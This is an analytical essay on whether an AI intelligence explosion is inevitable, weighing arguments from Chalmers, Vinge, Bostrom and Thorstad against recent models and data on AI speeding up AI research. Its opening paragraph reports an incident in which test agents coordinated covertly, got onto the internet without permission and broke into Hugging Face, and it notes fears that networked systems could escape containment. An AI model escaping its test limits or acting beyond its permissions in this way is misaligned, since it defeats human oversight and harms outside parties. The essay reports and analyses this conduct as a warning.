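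There is less evidence of AI's reach than of its ability. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to do security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They escaped the limits of their test but reached only one company. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, think that more capable systems might form networks that people could not contain, which in the extreme case could lead to human extinction. They also point out that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much overall, since experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

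Chalmers also recognized that a machine that keeps getting better at programming might not get correspondingly better at science, war or diplomacy. He called the strength of the links between these abilities a substantive open question. The question is more pressing now that AI is improving fastest at work a computer can check.

### Many attempts and a shared obstacle

Another argument for inevitability is that many companies and governments are trying to build such a machine, and only one has to succeed. If they make 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that all fail is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the chance of at least one success is 99.4%.

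Now suppose there is a 30% chance that an obstacle stops every attempt, and that each attempt has a 5% chance of success if there is no obstacle. The chance of at least one success falls to 0.7 × 99.4%, or about 70%.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if all are independent | Chance with a 30% risk of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 28% |
| 50 | 92% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 69.6% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 70% |

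No number of attempts can raise the last column above 70%. Failures are also evidence that the obstacle exists. After 20 failures, its probability rises from 30% to 54%, and after 100, to about 99%. Someone who treats the attempts as independent would still give the next one a 5% chance, however many had failed.

A shared obstacle could be a physical limit, an idea that nobody has had, or a treaty that governments enforce. A break in the supply of chips could also stop every project, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, but the projects could resume when the shortage ended. Only a permanent obstacle would rule out a singularity forever. A singularity is certain to happen eventually only if its cumulative hazard, meaning its hazard rate added up over all future time, is infinite, and no record of past attempts can establish that.

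Vinge argued that restraint would fail because there would be repeated attempts, so if one country held back, another would go ahead. He thought the advantages of automation were so compelling that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This argument works for obstacles that affect one competitor at a time, but competitors' decisions depend on one another. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI of this kind, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. A country that reasons this way races because it expects others to race. If it could verify that the others had stopped, it would lose much of its reason to race, and a single agreement could then stop everyone.

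### Bostrom's urn and the technologies people left alone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make an atomic bomb from common materials. People can't uninvent a technology, so if the urn contains a black ball and they keep drawing, they should expect to draw it eventually. This can happen without invention speeding up, and a single black ball is enough to affect everyone.

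All the draws come from the same urn, however, and nobody knows what is in it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it holds no black balls, and that otherwise one ball in 100 is black. The chance of having drawn a black ball is then 32% after 100 random draws and never rises above 50%. On the same assumptions, 500 harmless draws would cut the chance that the urn holds any black balls to below 1%. But a real record of harmless draws is weaker evidence than this, because later inventions tend to be more powerful than earlier ones, which makes past draws a poor sample of future ones. The record is also biased, since no one would be left to record a draw that killed everyone.

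Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a world with limited policing, weak global governance and at least a few people willing to use any weapon. He doesn't say that disaster is inevitable, and much of the paper is about how to change those conditions. He doubts that humanity could give up technological development altogether, but he thinks it can influence which technologies are developed first.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, listed technologies that people have declined to pursue, or pursued much more slowly than they could have, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. American regulators also blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for decades, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Her most telling example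 is the genetic modification of people, which she argues would make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and no government started a programme of its own. If Vinge were right about every technology, rival countries would have hurried to catch up. At least two American start-ups have announced research on embryo editing since 2025, so this restraint may be weakening. Restraint failed outright with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

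These cases are enough to refute "if it can happen, it will" as a general rule, at least over a few decades. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the rewards are so different. An edited child takes 20 years to grow up, and there has never been much of a market for cloning people. AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues. These cases show that restraint is possible, but we can't infer from them how likely it is when so much money is at stake.

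### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's feedback loop was speculation in 1965, but by late 2026 AI companies were measuring parts of it. In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on how much research its coding agents can do unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

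The first figure doubled in seven months, but it can double only once more before it reaches 100%. It also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it isn't the share of all research that AI can do. An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), states that by mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

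This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up parts of AI research, but a loop can be real without being strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong it has to be. They ask how much faster algorithms improve when the existing algorithms are 1% better, with human labour and computing power held fixed. The answer has two parts:

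direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI's capabilities × effect of those capabilities on research) > 1

If making algorithms 1% better speeds up further improvements by more than 1% in total, the growth rate keeps rising, and if the total is below 1%, growth gradually fades. Suppose 1% better algorithms directly speed up improvements by 0.4%. They also raise AI's capabilities by 0.8%, and each 1% gain in capabilities speeds up research by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8%, so progress would slow down without more people or computers. If each 1% gain in capabilities sped up research by 0.9% instead, the total would be 1.12% and progress would accelerate.

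Using data available in September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each extra point on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to sustain an acceleration. They put the actual figure since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, so the loop was still too weak, although they thought it was getting stronger. They also correct Good, arguing that a machine that designs better machines need not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

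Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, while Chan and colleagues define it as years of progress taking place in months or less. Evidence for such rapid progress is not evidence that capabilities will become infinite, because training runs that take months set a minimum time for each generation, which rules out an infinity under Ord's conditions.

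### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that machine intelligence could keep accelerating for long enough to leave people far behind. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold, and only huge increases in labour and money kept the chips improving on schedule.

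The objection applies directly to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chalmers supported the thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the case concerns design skill and not intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both replies are convincing, and one early example can't show what happens 49 generations later.

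Recent economic models provide a different answer to Thorstad. They include the assumption that ideas get harder to find, but let the number of researchers grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research that make one another more productive, in an economy where higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. The result shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out a singularity. It doesn't predict one by 2032, because nobody has yet fully automated software research.

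Chan and colleagues use a simpler model, in which the quality of software, A, grows according to

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. Averages from three areas of AI research are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

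If the same doublings continued forever, they would take about 19 months in total. The tenfold speed-up is therefore complete less than two months before the formula becomes infinite, in the range where it is least reliable. Chan and colleagues reject the infinite result because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The inputs are also uncertain. The ratio of λ to β has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate, and in two of the three areas its 90% interval extends well below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made researchers look more productive than they were.

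Models of this kind usually treat better AI as more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If numbers can't replace talent, running more copies of today's systems would achieve less than the models predict, but making each system more talented would achieve more. The objection therefore doesn't clearly favour either side.

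Thorstad's second worry is bottlenecks. If AI makes 90% of a process instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. If AI makes 46% of it instantaneous, the process is 1.85 times faster. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99%, for example, raises the maximum speedup from ten times to 100 times. The mathematics is correct, but the reply assumes that the remaining tasks can be automated too, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Computing power for experiments could be another bottleneck. The limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and it isn't clear whether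 they have to.

His claim that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance is less persuasive. One of his examples is the Elo rating used in chess, where every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already conceded that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Anyone who uses either scale has to explain why it measures what matters.

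Even if software improvements run out, better chip designs or more chip factories might keep AI progress accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, the chip technology loop 65% and the chip production loop 80%. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 96.5%. But all three depend on automated research staying ahead of diminishing returns, so they could fail together. In the extreme case where the other two always fail when the chip production loop does, the chance is 80%. These estimates are judgements, and they apply only once AI research has been automated.

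Thorstad's demand for strong evidence was reasonable in 2024, and developments since then have met part of it. There is now direct evidence that AI contributes to its own improvement, and there are models in which this overcomes diminishing returns. We still lack evidence that this feedback loop would stay strong while capabilities grew by several orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues expect the returns to fall below the threshold eventually, as progress nears physical limits, but they don't know how far off those limits are.

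### Proposals to limit the pace

World population stopped growing hyperbolically because families changed their behaviour, and people are already responding to faster progress in AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They also want tools to verify that companies and countries keep to such limits. Verification would weaken the West Point cadets' reason for racing.

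Slowing AI is harder than slowing population growth in one respect, because an AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Most parents who had fewer children did so for their own benefit, without needing to check whether other families were doing the same. As AI progress accelerates, a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may also speed up its own programme or threaten to attack first.

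After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it confined work on its Astra model to more secure facilities because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow AI research overall, even inside the company that imposes the restriction.
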